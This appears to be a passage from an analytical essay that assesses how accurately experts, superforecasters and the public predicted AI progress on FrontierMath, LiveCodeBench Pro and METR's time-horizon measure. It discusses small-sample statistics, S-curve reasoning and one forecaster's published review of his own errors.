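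The expert medians also imply a sharp slowdown. In log-odds, they rise by 0.65 over the rest of 2025, by 0.50 a year in 2026 and 2027, and by 0.30 a year after that until 2030. The actual rise from 19% to 40.7% was 1.07. An expert could therefore forecast 75% by 2030, which sounds like rapid progress, while assuming that progress would soon become much slower.

### The panel's reasons

Panel members with high FrontierMath forecasts cited both past breakthroughs and existing methods. One pointed to the MATH benchmark, where scores rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought 70% to 80% or more was plausible on FrontierMath by 2028. Others noted that reasoning models were still new, that very large amounts of inference-time compute might already lift o3 or o4-mini well above 30%, and that mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

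Many people with low forecasts thought the score had passed the steepest part of its S-curve and was starting to level off. The record was then 19%. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so they could be right only if the ceiling was below 38%. The best score passed 38% before the end of the year.

Others named specific obstacles. A mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires creativity that linguistic patterns do not supply. Another forecaster who gave a low estimate thought progress would stay slow until models could train on richer human proofs. Several doubted that AI companies cared enough about mathematics, which looks wrong, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* lists FrontierMath among the new model's main results, at 40.3%. The worry about data is harder to judge because companies disclose little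 about their training. The mathematician may still be right about some kinds of mathematics, but FrontierMath did not turn out to require an ability that language models lack.

One forecaster who expected low scores made a better argument, that older benchmarks might be a poor guide to progress on FrontierMath. Their designers often chose problems just beyond the reach of AI at the time, whereas FrontierMath's designers aimed for the limits of human ability. This objection was reasonable, and nobody had the data to refute it then. But FrontierMath scores rose about as fast as the optimists had expected from progress on MATH.

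### Fifteen coding problems

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of problems from programming contests, with a new set every quarter to make leaks less likely. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, 99.9% of contestants fail to solve its hard problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on these hard problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

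Todd gives a different result, 53% by the end of 2025. Both figures could be right if they come from different runs on a small test. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set had 15 problems, which makes each worth 6.7 points, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Since 53% is eight out of 15, Todd's figure is probably a higher score on a set of the same size. It might instead be a mix-up with the best model's score on the medium problems, which was also 53% when the benchmark launched in 2025. The panel's forecast for 2026 was too low whichever figure is used.

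Fifteen problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A score of five out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. The expert median of 14% amounted to two problems, so it was off by three. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve five or more problems in about one in 20 such tests. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model tested once, but the forecasting question takes the best score from many models, which makes a lucky score much more likely.

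The commenter adds that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one hard problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised the best score from one problem to five, but raised the number of problems solved by at least one model by only two, so its jump looks smaller on that measure. Pooled runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 similarly showed more ability than any single run.

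The quarterly sets also seem to differ in difficulty. On Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, a leaderboard for the first quarter's problems, the highest value in what appears to be the hard column is 5.9%, or one problem in 17. The columns have no labels, so this is weak evidence. Still, a forecaster who assumes constant difficulty may be wrong by several problems for reasons unrelated to AI.

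Scores on the easier problems can't replace the missing results. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that their small model solved 87.0% of the easy problems from the second quarter of 2025 but only 27.6% of the medium ones. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 78.2% on LiveCodeBench Pro, but that figure isn't broken down by difficulty, so it can't settle the panel's question.

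### METR's time horizon

In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

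A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was the pace before 2024. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. The median expert was in effect still using the old trend, two years after the faster one began. The forecast could still be right if METR runs out of tasks long enough to test newer models, but the figure would have to rise by only 18 minutes in almost eight months.

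In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Even if the Mythos figure doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Superforecasters were closer to the trend than experts on this question, the reverse of what happened in the 2022 tournament.

### Todd's review

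In October 2026, Todd reviewed his own and other people's forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

His own clearest misses were on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. He says he split the difference between the old and new trends, thought in percentage points, and gave too little weight to a further acceleration. He corrected the first two mistakes by the end of 2025 and thinks his later forecasts were better. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon supports this, though the year was not over when he wrote.

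One of Todd's forecasts may have missed by less than he says. He reports forecasting 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and describes himself as more optimistic than most. The panel's published question asks about 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the experts' medians for 2025 and 2027 were 31% and 55%, so a forecast of 32% for 2026 would have been unusually pessimistic. If his forecast was for 2025, it was about eight points too low instead of more than 60.

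Todd's review is useful because he publishes his errors, but it covers one participant's selection of questions. He counts three forecasts inside his intervals and two outside, but some of the three had not reached their deadlines. His two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, probably have a common cause, because models do better on both benchmarks with long reasoning, which improved quickly in late 2025.

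Other evidence only partly supports his ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but Murphy and colleagues report similar FrontierMath forecasts from the two groups. In the AI Digest survey, a general belief in fast progress did not go with better forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant.

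Company leaders' forecasts are harder to assess because they rarely include percentiles and because the leaders know about their companies' unpublished results. A leader who predicts something in six months when it takes 18 has underestimated the wait by a factor of three, which is more than a slight error.

The most prominent forecast that proved somewhat too high is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. AI Futures Project, which published it, says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and later estimated that AI gave that much help only in late 2025. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

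### Where forecasters went wrong

Forecasters did better over one year than over several, but the comparison is skewed. Because a record score never falls, a long-range forecast of it can be proved wrong early only if it was too low. A forecast for 2030 that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. In a December 2024 survey, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. OpenAI announced such a result less than two years later. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated progress partly reflects how much sooner low forecasts can fail.

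Forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks with low starting scores. The survey's respondents were about 30 points too low on FrontierMath, where the record was 2% when they made their forecasts. The panel was at least 19 points too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had solved one problem in 15. On SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%, respondents were too high. People who think in percentage points and overlook ceilings would make errors like these. Cybench fits this pattern less well because the error was 20 points even though the starting score was 35%, but the outdated record partly explains that error.

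The effect of the type of task is harder to assess because a computer can score all of these benchmarks automatically, and most involve mathematics or programming. Forecasts about the wider world were wrong in both directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate benchmark scores is therefore a poor reason to raise forecasts about AI's effects on society.

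Extrapolating from past progress on benchmarks worked well when forecasters took a rate of improvement from a similar test and allowed for a ceiling on scores. The panel member who cited MATH made a more accurate forecast for FrontierMath than the median expert did. The same kind of argument led to an overly high forecast for SWE-bench Verified, because the test had too many faulty problems for scores to reach the usual saturation level.

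The argument from existing methods has a stronger record in this period than it had in 2021. Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and large answer-time budgets were all public when the panel made its FrontierMath forecasts, and the experts who relied on them were right about where the gains would come from. Most still gave numbers that were too low, because they could know that a method worked without knowing how fast companies would scale it up. The same few generations of models raised the scores on all three of the panel's benchmarks, so the three results are not independent confirmations of the argument.
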